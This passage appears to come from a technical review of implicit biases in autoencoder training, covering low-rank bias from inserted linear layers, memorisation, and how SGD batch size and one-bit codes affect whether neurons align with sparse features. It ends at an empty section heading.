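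Theory for nonlinear networks is more recent. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) says that earlier analyses relied on cases in which a nonlinear network behaves like a linear one. It studies ReLU networks directly and finds a low-rank bias as training escapes the first saddle.

### Linear layers inside a nonlinear autoencoder

Jing, Zbontar and LeCun (2020) built a method on this effect in *Implicit Rank-Minimizing Autoencoder*. They inserted square linear layers between a nonlinear encoder and decoder and trained everything together. The extra layers multiply out to a single matrix, which the encoder's last layer can absorb, so they don't let the network represent any new functions.

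The synthetic test used images of a single square or circle. Seven numbers describe each image: three for colour, two for position, one for size and one for shape. The code had 32 dimensions. With two extra layers, the code's rank came close to 7, while networks with an L1 or L2 penalty on the code used many more dimensions. The L1 comparison is less informative than it seems, because that penalty favours codes with few active units, which can still span every dimension.

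They also trained on CelebA, a set of face photographs, with a 512-dimensional code and four extra layers. The code again used far fewer dimensions than the plain autoencoder's. The MNIST results, from a 128-dimensional code, are the most informative. Image quality is scored on newly generated digits, and lower scores are better.

| Extra linear layers | Rank of the code | Image quality score |
|---|---|---|
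| 2 | 70 | 44.0 |
| 4 | 39 | 30.1 |
| 8 | 8 | 37.4 |
| 12 | 4 | 62.6 |

With eight layers, doubling the variance of their starting weights raised the rank from 8 to 43, and quadrupling it raised the rank to 66. Both trends match the theory of deep linear networks, even though these runs used Adam and ordinary starting weights.

In control experiments, adding nonlinearities between the extra layers removed the effect, so depth alone doesn't explain it. Making all the extra layers share one set of weights weakened it. Freezing the layers at their random starting values also weakened it, which shows that training them matters. Some compression remained even then, probably because a product of random matrices already stretches some directions much more than others.

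The rank of the code ranges from 70 to 4 on the same digits, so it is not an estimate of the dimension of the data. Some of the lowest values may reflect unfinished training, because Jing and colleagues chose the number of epochs so that the plain autoencoder's error would converge, and deeper products take longer to learn their weaker directions. *Implicit Greedy Rank Learning in Autoencoders via Overparameterized Linear Networks* (2021) studies the same kind of inserted layers and describes their training as greedy rank learning.

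### Estimating dimension, and what weight decay adds

Zeng and colleagues combined the extra layers with weight decay to estimate how many coordinates a physical system needs. Their main example was the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which produces chaotic waves. For a domain of length 22, several other methods had put the dimension at 8. The autoencoder mapped snapshots of 64 values to a 20-dimensional code, and the code's singular values fell sharply after the eighth. For lengths 44 and 66, the autoencoder gave estimates of 18 and 28, in line with earlier work suggesting that the dimension grows in proportion to length. A standard estimator based on neighbouring data points gave only about 4 and 7 for lengths 22 and 44.

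The method counts the coordinates needed to describe all the data at once, which can exceed the number needed for a small patch. For a path winding around the surface of a torus, it gave three dimensions for the whole dataset and two for small patches. *Autoencoding Dynamics* (2025) examines such topological limits on autoencoders.

On the 5-dimensional noise, Zeng and colleagues also tested weight decay and linear layers separately. With weight decay alone, the code still used essentially all 20 dimensions. With linear layers alone, the singular values dropped sharply after the fifth. With both, the singular values after the fifth fell to about 10⁻¹⁶ of the largest.

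The proposed explanation comes from a linear autoencoder close to convergence. If one layer is slightly too strong and another slightly too weak, the errors can cancel in the product of the layers' weights, and the reconstruction loss then has no gradient to correct them. With m extra layers, the error in the product shrinks at a rate proportional to m + 2, but m + 1 independent combinations of errors don't shrink at all unless weight decay is added, which makes them shrink slowly. Similarly, in the network trained on the wave equation, the surplus singular values fell steadily with weight decay but rose, fell and rose again without it.

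Weight decay in a deep product also penalises rank directly. A direction of strength σ, built from N equal factors, adds Nσ^(2/N) to the sum of squared weights. Suppose a total strength of 1 can go to one direction or be split evenly between two. With one matrix, the split gives the smaller sum, 0.5 against 1. With two matrices, both sums are 2, and with four, the split gives the larger sum, 5.7 against 4. The combined method therefore mixes the optimiser's bias with an explicit penalty that favours low rank, and only the runs without weight decay isolate the optimiser's bias.

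Weight decay may not always be necessary. *Reduced Representations of Rayleigh-Bénard Flows via Autoencoders* (2024), a study of fluids heated from below, used the extra linear layers but left out Zeng and colleagues' additional loss terms because those terms did not change the final results. The count can vary between training runs. Jing and colleagues reported a rank of 8 for their model on MNIST, while Zeng and colleagues obtained 10 with the same model and 9 after adding weight decay.

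Data made of independent sparse features are a harder case than any of these. Each input has few nonzero entries, but the dataset varies in every direction, so a linear code of lower rank loses information about some of the features. A bias toward low rank would therefore make the features harder to recover.

### Memorising the data or learning to copy

Low rank can also result from a shortage of training data. *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders* (Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues, 2018) considers a single-layer linear autoencoder x̂ = Wx with fewer training examples than input dimensions. The identity matrix would reproduce every possible input, but gradient descent from W = 0 converges to the projection onto the span of the training examples. Training on 50 images therefore gives a matrix of rank at most 50, even if the images were drawn from a much more varied source.

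If W starts at a random matrix R, the part of W that the data don't constrain keeps its initial values. *Identity Crisis* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2019) proves this for a single training example. The trained network reproduces the component of a new input along the example and multiplies the perpendicular component by R. An input unrelated to the training image therefore comes out as noise.

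Zhang and colleagues found that deeper fully connected networks fail differently. When trained on a single image, both ReLU and linear networks with six layers tended to output that image whatever the input. In the linear case, this is what the saddle-to-saddle account would predict, since a rank-one map fits one example perfectly and no error remains to drive the rank higher. Low-rank bias and memorisation can thus be the same effect, differing only in the amount of training data.

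Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position, can instead learn to approximate the identity from one digit. Those with up to about five layers did this well, while a 20-layer network learned to output that digit whatever the input. Some networks of intermediate depth acted like edge detectors. For one layer, the architecture explains much of the success, because a single image supplies many small patches, and if they vary in enough directions, the identity is the only filter that fits. Deeper networks can fit the digit either way, so the different outcomes reflect a bias that depends on depth. When trained on 60,000 digits, a 20-layer convolutional network came reasonably close to the identity even on other kinds of image, but a 10-layer fully connected ReLU network did not.

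The activation function determines what form memorisation can take. A linear map that reproduces two images also reproduces every linear combination of them, so it can store their span but can't single out either image. Nonlinear networks can single out individual training images. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a seven-layer network on 100 digits and found that repeatedly feeding its output back in, starting from new images, almost always led to one of the training digits. A 14-layer network trained on 20 digits produced training digits from new images in a single pass. Making the networks wider or deeper increased the share of training images recovered, although larger networks could also represent more complicated functions.

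A network that behaves this way can still reconstruct new data well. Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network can have arbitrarily small average error on new data while inputs near the training examples still converge to them. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019) prove in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory* that training stores an example in this way, but only when there is a single training example.

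### Few active units

*Why Regularized Auto-Encoders learn Sparse Representation?* analyses how training can produce codes with few active units when the data have mean zero and identity covariance. A hidden unit first computes ⟨w, x⟩ + b, where b is its trainable bias. Since the data have mean zero, this quantity has average b, and lowering b makes the unit active less often.

The analysis assumes an explicit regulariser throughout. If the regulariser increases with b, gradient descent on it pushes b down. The paper proves that if this push exceeds the largest possible opposing push from the reconstruction loss, the average input to the activation function falls at every step. The activation function must also approach zero for very negative inputs, as ReLU and the sigmoid do but tanh does not. Contractive and denoising autoencoders, two common types, have suitable regularisers. Contractive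 autoencoders penalise the sensitivity of the code to small changes in the input. Denoising autoencoders learn to reconstruct clean inputs from noisy ones, which has a similar effect.

The experiments used autoencoders with 1,000 hidden units, trained on MNIST digits and small patches of CIFAR-10 photographs. With sigmoid units and weight vectors of length one, stronger regularisation reliably reduced the share of active units. With ReLU units, stronger regularisation did the same in denoising autoencoders, but strengthening the contractive penalty made no difference.

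In the contractive result, gradient descent fails to find sparsity that the objective rewards. For ReLU units with weight vectors of length one, the contractive penalty is proportional to the average number of active units, so lower biases would reduce it. But for any single input, a tiny change in a unit's bias b almost never switches the unit on or off. The computed gradient of the penalty with respect to b is therefore zero, so the penalty doesn't move the biases toward a sparser code.

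## Does a single neuron stay near its starting direction?

The contractive autoencoder's objective rewarded sparsity, but gradient descent failed to find a sparse solution. Ghosh and colleagues study almost the reverse case, a single neuron whose loss is the same whether or not it lines up with a feature. Whether this neuron keeps its starting direction depends on the batch size. It does so, as far as the data allow, if every step uses the whole training set, but if every step leaves out at least one data point, it eventually turns to match a single data point.

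The network is a single tied neuron, x̂ = wφ(⟨w, x⟩), where φ is either the identity or a ReLU. The training set consists of the m dictionary vectors a₁, …, a_m, each appearing once. These vectors are orthonormal in d dimensions, so m is at most d.

### A loss that is indifferent to direction

Take the linear neuron first, and write cᵢ = ⟨w, aᵢ⟩ for its coordinate along data point i. The squared error on that point is ‖aᵢ − cᵢw‖² = 1 − cᵢ²(2 − ‖w‖²). Averaging over the data and halving gives

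L = ½ − Φ(2 − ‖w‖²)/(2m),

where Φ is the sum of all the cᵢ², which is the squared length of the part of w that lies in the span of the data. The loss depends on w only through Φ and ‖w‖². It is lowest, at (m − 1)/(2m), when w has length one and lies entirely in the span, and every such vector is equally good.

Suppose m = 100. A neuron equal to a₁ reproduces that point perfectly and outputs zero for the other 99, for a total squared error of 99. A neuron that mixes all 100 points equally has cᵢ = 0.1 for each and a squared error of 0.99 on each, which also totals 99. The same tie occurs in linear autoencoders whose data have covariance I. Only the training algorithm and the starting weights can break it.

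### Full-batch descent only rescales

The gradient of the loss on a single point aᵢ is cᵢ[(‖w‖² − 2)aᵢ + cᵢw]. A gradient step on that point therefore lengthens w along aᵢ and shrinks the whole vector slightly. For a batch of several points, let u be the sum of cᵢ² over the batch. One step then multiplies each coordinate of w by a single factor:

- 1 + η(2 − u − ‖w‖²) for the data points in the batch,
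- 1 − ηu for every other direction.

Here the step size η multiplies the sum of the gradients in the batch, not their average.

With the full batch, all m data coordinates get the same factor at every step, so the ratios between them never change. The directions outside the span shrink to zero, and Φ rises to 1. Ghosh and colleagues prove that if ‖w₀‖ < 1 and η is at most 1/5, the neuron converges to

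w = Πw₀/‖Πw₀‖,

where Π is the projection onto the span of the data. Training deletes the part of the starting vector that the data can't reach and rescales the rest to length one.

This endpoint depends on the data only through their span. Any other set of perpendicular unit vectors with the same span as a₁, …, a_m would produce the same neuron, so full-batch descent cannot locate the features.

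How close the neuron stays to its starting direction depends on how much of the space the data fill. The cosine similarity between w₀ and the endpoint is ‖Πw₀‖/‖w₀‖, which is about √(m/d) for a random Gaussian start. That is 1 when m = d, 0.71 when m is half of d, and 0.1 when there is one data point per hundred dimensions. With very few data points, even full-batch descent turns the neuron far from its starting direction, because most of the random start lies outside the span of the data.

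### Smaller batches break the tie

Ghosh and colleagues illustrate the difference between full-batch descent and training on one point at a time with data points a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0, 1) and a neuron that starts at (0.1, 0.08). Full-batch descent stretches this vector to length one, ending at about (0.78, 0.62). With one point at a time and a step size of 1/4, a first step on a₁ gives (0.149, 0.080), while a first step on a₂ gives (0.100, 0.120), so a single draw can change which coordinate is larger.

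Ghosh, Frei and colleagues (2022) ran the same example in an earlier workshop paper, *Gradient dynamics of single-neuron autoencoders on orthogonal data*. The neuron started closer to a₁, but SGD took it to a₂ because a₂ came up more often in the early steps.

Early luck explains why one coordinate gets ahead, but not why the other one disappears. For that, suppose w is already close to a₁, so that c₁ is about 1 and some other coordinate cⱼ is small. With batches of size one, the factors above simplify:

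- A step on a₁ multiplies cⱼ by 1 − η.
- A step on aⱼ multiplies cⱼ by 1 + η.
- A step on any other point leaves cⱼ almost unchanged.

The first two events are equally likely, so the average factor is 1, as expected when the loss is flat in that direction. But one event of each kind shrinks cⱼ, because together they multiply it by (1 + η)(1 − η) = 1 − η². With η = 0.2, each such pair reduces cⱼ to 96% of its previous value, and over a long run cⱼ goes to zero.

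The full proof has to cover the whole of training, including the stretch in which several coordinates are of similar size. It follows the quantity

R = log(largest |cᵢ| / sum of the other |cᵢ|).

Under full-batch descent, R stays at its starting value. Under mini-batch SGD, R rises when the batch contains the leading point and may fall when it doesn't. Once R is large, the rises outweigh the falls on average. With batches of size one, the average gain per step is at least η²/(2m), and Ghosh and colleagues show that the gain is positive for every batch size below m. They then apply a theorem about random walks whose behaviour varies over time, which requires that the steps have bounded size and that the walk always has some chance of reaching any given height. Under those conditions, R goes to infinity with probability 1.

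For any batch size smaller than m, with ‖w₀‖ < 1 and η at most 1/5, the neuron converges to a single data point, up to sign. The sign is fixed from the start because every factor is positive, so no coordinate crosses zero. The theorem doesn't give the probability of ending at each point. The two-dimensional example used a step size slightly above the limit of 1/5 and still converged, so the limit probably just simplifies the proof.

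SGD with a constant step size usually keeps fluctuating around a minimum instead of converging to a single point. Here it can stop at w = aᵢ because the neuron reproduces aᵢ perfectly and outputs zero for every other data point, so the gradient vanishes for each data point separately. At a mixture, the individual gradients are not zero and cancel only when summed over the full dataset, so full-batch descent can stop at any mixture but SGD cannot.

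### How long the turn takes

Read literally, the theorem implies that the outcome changes abruptly with batch size. Batches of 99 out of 100 points lead to a single feature, while batches of all 100 lead to a mixture. The time needed changes much more gradually, and the same reasoning about small coordinates gives an estimate of it.

With batches of b points, a small coordinate is multiplied by 1 − η when the batch contains the leading point but not the coordinate's own point, and by 1 + η in the opposite case. Each case has probability q = b(m − b)/(m(m − 1)), so the logarithm of the coordinate falls by about qη² per step. Most software averages the gradients in a batch instead of summing them, so η = α/b for a nominal learning rate α. The table uses m = 100 and α = 0.2.

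| Batch size | Steps for a small coordinate to shrink by a factor of e | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,450 | 25 |
| 10 | 27,500 | 2,750 |
| 50 | 250,000 | 124,000 |
| 99 | 24 million | 24 million |
| 100 | never | never |

By comparison, full-batch descent at the same learning rate needs only about 1,000 steps to bring a neuron of length 0.1 close to length one, after which the loss stops falling. A researcher who trained with half the data in each batch and stopped when the loss levelled off would find the neuron still pointing roughly in its starting direction. The theorem describes where training ends if it continues indefinitely, and with large batches, getting there may take far more steps than any realistic run.

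By the same estimate, the effect depends on taking finite steps. Halving the learning rate doubles the number of steps needed to fit the data but quadruples the number needed to eliminate the smaller coordinates. In the gradient flow limit, SGD follows the full-batch path and the bias toward single data points disappears.

### Is it the randomness or the batch size?

Mini-batch SGD uses fewer points per step than full-batch descent and chooses them at random. To separate these two effects, Ghosh and colleagues also analyse cyclic SGD, which goes through the points one at a time in a fixed order. They prove that, for two points in two dimensions, it also converges to a single data point. They assume that the neuron starts with positive coordinates, that its coordinate along the point visited first is at least as large as the other, and that the step size is at most 1/4.

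The proof shows that the ratio of the smaller coordinate to the larger one falls with every pass. In the worked example, the first pass lowers it only from 0.800 to 0.798, but the decline speeds up as the neuron grows. Near the end, each pass multiplies the ratio by about 1 − η², which is 0.94 here. This factor is the same product of one gain and one loss as before, but in a fixed order. So the neuron can align with a data point without randomness, as long as the algorithm takes a separate step for each point. The steps for points already reproduced well then shrink the coordinates of the others.

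Randomness affects which data point the neuron reaches. In the example, cyclic SGD ended at a₁, the data point closest to the start, while random SGD ended at a₂. Under the cyclic theorem, the starting weights fully determine which feature the neuron learns, even though the neuron doesn't keep its starting direction.

The theorem is much narrower than the one for random batches. Ghosh and colleagues expect the result to hold for any number of points and dimensions, and their simulations support this, but they haven't proved it.

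### How far the neuron turns

In the two-dimensional example, SGD doesn't turn the neuron very far. The starting vector has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with a₁ and 0.62 with a₂, so the final direction resembles the initial one whether the neuron ends at a₁ or a₂. Whether SGD moves the neuron far from its start depends on the number of dimensions.

In 200 dimensions, even the closest of 200 features typically has a cosine of only about 0.2 with a random starting vector, so a neuron that ends at a single feature must end nearly perpendicular to its starting direction. Ghosh and colleagues state this for Gaussian starting weights, with m growing in proportion to d. Their statement holds with a probability that approaches 1 as d grows.

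| Training | Largest cosine with any data point | Cosine with the starting direction |
|---|---|---|
| Full batch | at most of order √(log d / d) | stays above a positive constant |
| Any smaller batch | 1 | at most of order √(log d / d) |

The simulations in the 2022 paper match this. Ghosh and colleagues trained a ReLU neuron in 100 dimensions on 100 random datasets of 20 points and 100 of 80 points. After full-batch training, the cosine between the neuron and its best-matching data point averaged 0.61 with 20 points and 0.39 with 80. When they trained on one point at a time, in random or cyclic order, it was 1.0 every time.

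If we keep about ten coordinates of a random vector, the largest in magnitude divided by the norm of the kept coordinates is about 0.61. A cosine of 0.61 is therefore not partial feature learning, though it may look like it. A researcher who measured only the best match would need this baseline to interpret it.

### A ReLU neuron sees only half of the data

Replacing the identity with a ReLU changes surprisingly little. If ⟨w, aᵢ⟩ is negative, the neuron outputs zero for aᵢ and that point contributes no gradient. Because coordinates never change sign under the conditions of the theorems, the set of points with positive coordinates is fixed at the start. Call it S⁺. Training a ReLU neuron on all m points is then the same as training a linear neuron on S⁺ alone, and both theorems carry over:

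- Full-batch descent converges to the projection of w₀ onto the span of S⁺, rescaled to length one.
- Mini-batch SGD converges to one of the points in S⁺, always with a positive sign.

For a random start, S⁺ contains about half of the data, and the neuron can never learn the other features, however it is trained. If S⁺ is empty, which is unlikely, the neuron never moves. Full-batch descent also turns the neuron further than in the linear case, because it removes every negative coordinate. When m = d, the cosine between the neuron's final and starting directions is about 0.71, compared with 1 in the linear case.

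The ReLU also makes the two endpoints differ in sharpness, meaning how steeply the loss curves upward around a minimum. Ghosh and colleagues find that the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, is 4/m at both endpoints. But the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature in all directions, differs. For d = m = 200 with half of the coordinates positive, their formulas give a trace of 0.27 for the full-batch solution and 0.52 for the SGD solution. Smaller batches therefore lead to the sharper minimum by this measure, contrary to the common hypothesis that they lead to flatter minima, which then perform better on new data. For large m, the gap between the traces is about 1/4 by these formulas, although the paper gives it as 1/2.

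The geometry of the minima explains the gap. For a ReLU neuron, the best solutions are the unit vectors in the span of the data with no negative coordinates. In two dimensions they form a quarter circle with the data points at its two ends. The full-batch solution typically lies between these ends, where moving either way along the arc leaves the loss unchanged. At an end, moving past the arc raises the loss, so the average curvature is higher. In the linear case the minima form a complete circle, and both measures of sharpness are the same everywhere on it.

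SGD thus ends at the corners of the set of minima, even though they are sharper, because the gradient noise vanishes there. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that sharpness may not be the best way to describe the effect of batch size. In this model, the number of data points that make up the neuron is clearly more informative.

### What the tie and the one-hot data contribute

The data in these theorems are special in several ways, some of which strongly affect whether the result applies to sparse features in general.

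The training points are themselves the features, so a neuron that has learned a feature has also memorised a training example. The theorems therefore can't distinguish learning features from memorising examples. Distinguishing them would require data in which each example combines several features, so that a neuron could match an example without matching any single feature.

Such data would also remove the reason SGD converges. Suppose w equals a₁ and the next input is a₁ + a₂. The neuron outputs only a₁, so the gradient step pushes w toward a₂. With 200 features and a firing probability of 0.05, about ten are active at a time, and nearly every input that activates the neuron produces a similar push. The aligned solution is then no longer free of noise, so the argument for convergence no longer holds. SGD might still spend most of its time near the features, but the theorem gives no reason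 to expect it.

The exact tie in the loss matters less. If one feature is more common than the others, the loss is lowest when the neuron matches it, and full-batch descent will eventually reach that minimum, but SGD on single points may not. At η = 0.2, the neuron's small coordinate along another feature is multiplied by 1.2 whenever that feature appears and by 0.8 whenever the neuron's current feature appears. The other feature must therefore appear about 1.22 times as often as the current one before the coordinate grows in the long run. A neuron can settle permanently on a feature somewhat less common than the most common one, so the bias toward single features can outweigh a small difference in loss.

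### Several neurons

Ghosh and colleagues leave autoencoders with several neurons to future work, and ask whether small batches have similar effects there on more general sparse data. Their 2025 journal version still covers a single neuron and perpendicular data. Nguyen and colleagues study many neurons and larger dictionaries, but they use variants of full-batch descent that start close to the true features.

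The reasoning above suggests a partial answer for linear networks with tied weights. Consider n neurons with perpendicular weight vectors of length one, trained on the same m data points, with n smaller than m. The gradient for a single data point is zero only if the network reproduces that point perfectly or outputs zero for it. For this to hold at every point, the n weight vectors must span the same subspace as n of the data points. If SGD with small batches settles at all, it must settle on such a subspace, whereas full-batch descent stays in its starting subspace.

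That would still not align individual neurons with features. The code of a linear network can rotate without changing the loss, and a rotation turns every mini-batch gradient in the same way, so the noise can't favour one rotation over another. Two neurons could settle on the plane spanned by a₁ and a₂ while each remained a mixture of both. A single neuron avoids this problem because a one-dimensional code can only change sign. Aligning each of several neurons with its own feature would therefore need something that breaks the rotational symmetry, such as a nonlinearity.

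## Why can a one-bit autoencoder ignore the sparsity of its data?

Kögler and colleagues prove that sparse data need not pull each hidden unit toward a feature, even though applying an activation function to each unit separately breaks the rotational symmetry of a linear code. In their model, training on sparse Gaussian data follows practically the same path as training on dense Gaussian data, and the encoder ends near its random initialization.

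### One bit per hidden unit

The model is x̂ = A·sign(Bx). Each of the n hidden units outputs +1 or −1, so the code has r bits per input entry.

With a smooth activation such as tanh, training could undo the nonlinearity. Scaling B by a small ε and A by 1/ε gives the output (1/ε)A·tanh(εBx), which is close to ABx because tanh(t) ≈ t near zero. The network would then behave like a linear autoencoder and could reconstruct every input at r = 1. The sign function prevents this, since sign(εt) = sign(t) for any positive ε. Only the directions of the rows of B affect the code, so we can assume the rows have unit length.

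### The baseline for dense Gaussian data

Shevchenko, Kögler and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limits of Two-layer Autoencoders, and Achieving Them with Gradient Methods*, solve the case without sparsity. If the entries of x are independent standard normal variables and the rows bᵢ have length one, then

E[sign(⟨bᵢ, x⟩)x] = √(2/π) bᵢ,  E[sign(⟨bᵢ, x⟩)sign(⟨bⱼ, x⟩)] = (2/π) arcsin⟨bᵢ, bⱼ⟩.

Expanding the squared error and substituting these averages gives

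L = 1 − (2/d)√(2/π) tr(BA) + (2/(πd)) tr[AᵀA arcsin(BBᵀ)],

where the arcsine acts on each entry of the matrix. For r ≤ 1, the lowest possible error is 1 − 2r/π. The network attains it exactly when the rows of B are orthonormal and A = √(2/π)Bᵀ, so the best decoder is proportional to the encoder's transpose even if the experimenter didn't tie the weights. The error is 0.68 at r = 0.5 and 0.36 at r = 1, compared with 0.5 and 0 for a linear autoencoder.

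All orthonormal encoders, including the identity matrix and every rotation, do equally well here. The activation function prevents us from rotating the code freely, as we could before, but the encoders still tie because rotating the input doesn't change the distribution of Gaussian data.

Gradient descent reaches this minimum by evening out the singular values of B. In high dimensions, randomly chosen rows are nearly perpendicular. The off-diagonal entries of BBᵀ are then small, and the arcsine barely changes them. The diagonal entries go from 1 to π/2. So arcsin(BBᵀ) ≈ BBᵀ + αI with α = π/2 − 1 ≈ 0.57, and with the best decoder the loss is approximately

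L ≈ 1 − (1/d) Σᵢ sᵢ²/(sᵢ² + α),

where the sᵢ are the singular values. Since every row has length one, the sᵢ² always add up to n. Each term in the sum rises more and more slowly as sᵢ² increases, so the loss is lowest when all the singular values equal 1. At r = 0.5, a random encoder with the best decoder has an error of about 0.72, and training the encoder lowers it only to 0.68.

The small singular values catch up with the large ones here, whereas in products of several weight matrices the large ones grow faster and produce a low-rank bias. Shevchenko and colleagues prove for tied weights and r ≤ 1 that gradient flow from any full-rank encoder keeps the encoder at full rank and converges to orthonormal rows. An encoder that started below full rank would never gain the missing dimensions.

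### The same path on sparse data

Kögler and colleagues prove their theorem for sparse Gaussian data with any fixed firing probability p. At each step, the algorithm sets A to the best decoder for the current B. It then moves B down the gradient of the average loss, adds a little Gaussian noise and rescales B's rows to length one. The rows start in random directions, and the step size η is proportional to 1/√d.

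Write the initial encoder as B(0) = US(0)Vᵀ. For r < 1 and any fixed limit T on the total training time ηt, the following holds with a probability that approaches 1 as d grows:

B(t) = US(t)Vᵀ + R(t),

‖S(t)S(t)ᵀ − I‖ ≤ Ce^(−cηt),  ‖R(t)‖ → 0 as d → ∞.

Here ‖·‖ is the largest singular value of a matrix, and C and c are constants that don't depend on d. The singular vectors stay near their initial values while the singular values go to 1. The error approaches 1 − 2r/π, the value for dense Gaussian data. The theorem also shows that if we train one encoder on sparse data and another on dense data from the same start, the largest difference between them during training goes to zero as d grows.

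The encoder therefore ends near UVᵀ, the same matrix that a tied linear autoencoder reaches on data with covariance I. No other matrix with orthonormal rows is closer to B(0). For any matrix Q with orthonormal rows, the squared distance between Q and B(0), summed over all entries, is 2n − 2tr(QᵀB(0)). The trace can't exceed the sum of the singular values of B(0), and Q = UVᵀ attains that sum.

The same calculation shows that the average cosine similarity between a row's initial and final directions equals the average singular value of B(0). For a large random encoder, that is about 0.99 at r = 0.1 and about 0.85 as r approaches 1. The rows reach a random-rotation solution by turning only as far as they must to become perpendicular, which is further when there are more rows.

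### How the sparsity drops out

The proof begins by writing a sparse input x as a dense one with some entries set to zero. Let g be a standard Gaussian vector and m a random mask whose entries are 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Then x = (m ∘ g)/√p, where ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

The second step moves the mask from the data into the weights. Since ⟨b, m ∘ g⟩ = ⟨m ∘ b, g⟩, erasing an input entry has the same effect as setting the matching column of B to zero. For any one mask, the code is therefore the code of a dense Gaussian input under a masked encoder B_m. The sign function ignores the lengths of its rows, so we can rescale them to one and call the result B̂_m. The Gaussian formula now applies. Up to constants, and with A suitably rescaled, the loss is the average over masks of

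tr[AᵀA arcsin(B̂_mB̂_mᵀ)] − (2/√p) tr(AB̂_m).

The third step replaces the masked quantities with their averages. If a row of length one spreads its weight over many inputs, masking reduces its squared length to about p. For a random row with d = 200 and p = 0.4, the remaining squared length is typically 0.40 ± 0.06, and for d = 20,000 it is 0.400 ± 0.006. Rescaling the row is therefore almost the same as dividing it by √p. The second term becomes (2/p) tr(AB_m), and because B_m is pB on average, p cancels and leaves 2 tr(AB).

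The same cancellation happens in the first term, where the overlap between two masked rows, divided by p, averages to their original overlap. The average of an arcsine isn't the arcsine of the average, but the overlaps are only of order 1/√d, up to logarithms, so the arcsine differs from the identity by a cubic term of order d^(−3/2). These corrections vanish as d grows, even when taken together as a matrix.

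What remains is a gradient that acts only on the singular values. During a small step, each sᵢ changes in proportion to

sᵢ[1/(α + sᵢ²)² − average of sⱼ²/(α + sⱼ²)² over all j].

The formula doesn't contain p, so it's the same for sparse and dense data, and applying it doesn't change U or V. The final part of the proof bounds how much the small errors can grow over thousands of steps.

The averaging step works only if each row's weights are spread over many inputs. A feature-aligned row has a single nonzero entry, which the mask either keeps or erases, so its squared length after masking is 1 or 0, not close to p. The argument therefore applies along the path from a random start, where the rows stay spread out, but not to every possible encoder.

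### Is the optimiser or the decoder to blame?

Gradient descent ends close to its random start, but the solution it finds has a lower error than the feature-aligned one at r = 1 and p = 0.4. In high dimensions, a random rotation has an error of 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36, while a feature-aligned encoder has an error of 1 − 2p/π, or about 0.75.

The aligned encoder does badly because the sign function has no output for zero. Each hidden unit encodes the sign of one input entry. At p = 0.4, 60% of the entries are zero, and Kögler and colleagues assign those entries a random sign. A linear decoder has to use the same magnitude for every entry. The best magnitude is about 0.50, which adds error to every zero entry and is much too small for most of the nonzero ones. The aligned error grows as the data get sparser, reaching 0.97 at p = 0.05, while the error of a random rotation stays near 0.36 if d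 is large enough.

We can extend the comparison to other orthonormal encoders. Suppose the decoder is a multiple of Bᵀ. Because the code always has squared length n, the best multiple gives an error of

L = 1 − rμ²,

where μ is the average of |⟨bᵢ, x⟩| over inputs and hidden units. For sparse Gaussian data, ⟨b, x⟩ is normal once we fix the mask, with variance Z = Σⱼ mⱼbⱼ²/p. Its average absolute value is then √(2/π)·√Z. Since Z averages 1, the average of √Z is at most 1, and it comes close to 1 only if the mask hardly changes Z. No encoder of this type can therefore have an error below 1 − 2r/π, and rows that spread their weight more evenly come closer to it.

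For p = 0.4 and r = 1, the error falls steadily as each row combines more features, with equal weights and with signs chosen to keep the rows perpendicular.

| Features combined in each row | Error |
|---|---|
| 1 (feature-aligned) | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 0.38 |
| very many | 0.36 |

The one-bit code and the linear decoder thus cause the lack of alignment through their effect on the loss. For dense Gaussian data, Shevchenko and colleagues point out that no decoder can improve on an error of 1 − 2r/π if the encoder is a random rotation and r ≤ 1. But for sparse data, Kögler and colleagues get a lower error by adding a nonlinearity after A. The bits of a randomly rotated code therefore contain information about sparsity that a linear decoder can't use.

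The rotation the network learns still depends on the optimiser. For large d, almost all rotations have practically the same error, and gradient descent converges to the one nearest its starting point. This is the implicit bias in this model, and it does not favour the coordinate axes because both the updates and the random start treat all input directions alike. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) proves that the same symmetry is a handicap in supervised learning when the target is sparse and noisy.

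The theorem establishes where gradient descent goes from a random start, but not that it reaches the global minimum, so a random rotation may not be the best possible encoder for sparse Gaussian data. The bound above assumes orthonormal rows and a decoder proportional to Bᵀ, and an encoder with overlapping rows might do better.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem fixes the training time, lets the dimension go to infinity, and only then lets the time go to infinity. So for a network of fixed size, it doesn't rule out a slow drift away from UVᵀ late in training. Such a drift is possible in general, since on some other kinds of data the same network stays at the Gaussian error for a while and then improves. For sparse Gaussian data, the formula for L suggests that the drift wouldn't lead to the features. At d = 200, p = 0.4 and r = 1, the formula gives a typical random rotation an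 error of 0.367, slightly above the limit of 0.363, and spreading the weights more evenly closes that gap.

The theorem also gives no useful guarantee at realistic sizes. Its error terms include a factor of log¹⁰(d)/√d, which is over a million at d = 200 and doesn't fall below 1 until d is around 10³⁹. Bounds of this kind are usually very loose, so the real error may be far smaller, but evidence for networks of ordinary size has to come from experiments. The constants also depend on p. At d = 200 and p = 0.05, only about ten entries of an input are nonzero, so replacing the mask by its average is a rough approximation.

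Other conditions seem less important. The theorem requires r < 1, but Shevchenko and colleagues think the same restriction in their Gaussian theorem is probably an artefact of the proof, because their experiments converged to the minimum even when r was 1 or more. They also expect convergence from any non-degenerate start. For sparse data, however, the averaging argument would fail if training started close to the features.

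Unlike ordinary training, the algorithm solves for the best A at every step, which removes any influence of the decoder's starting weights. It also normalises the rows, which is harmless for a sign network because its output doesn't depend on their lengths. The noise it adds is small, with a standard deviation of at most order 1/d per weight. This noise keeps the gradient well defined despite the jump in the sign function, but doesn't simulate mini-batch noise. The updates otherwise follow the exact gradient of the average loss, so the theorem can't show a batch-size effect like the one Ghosh and colleagues found for a single neuron.

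### Checks with SGD and images

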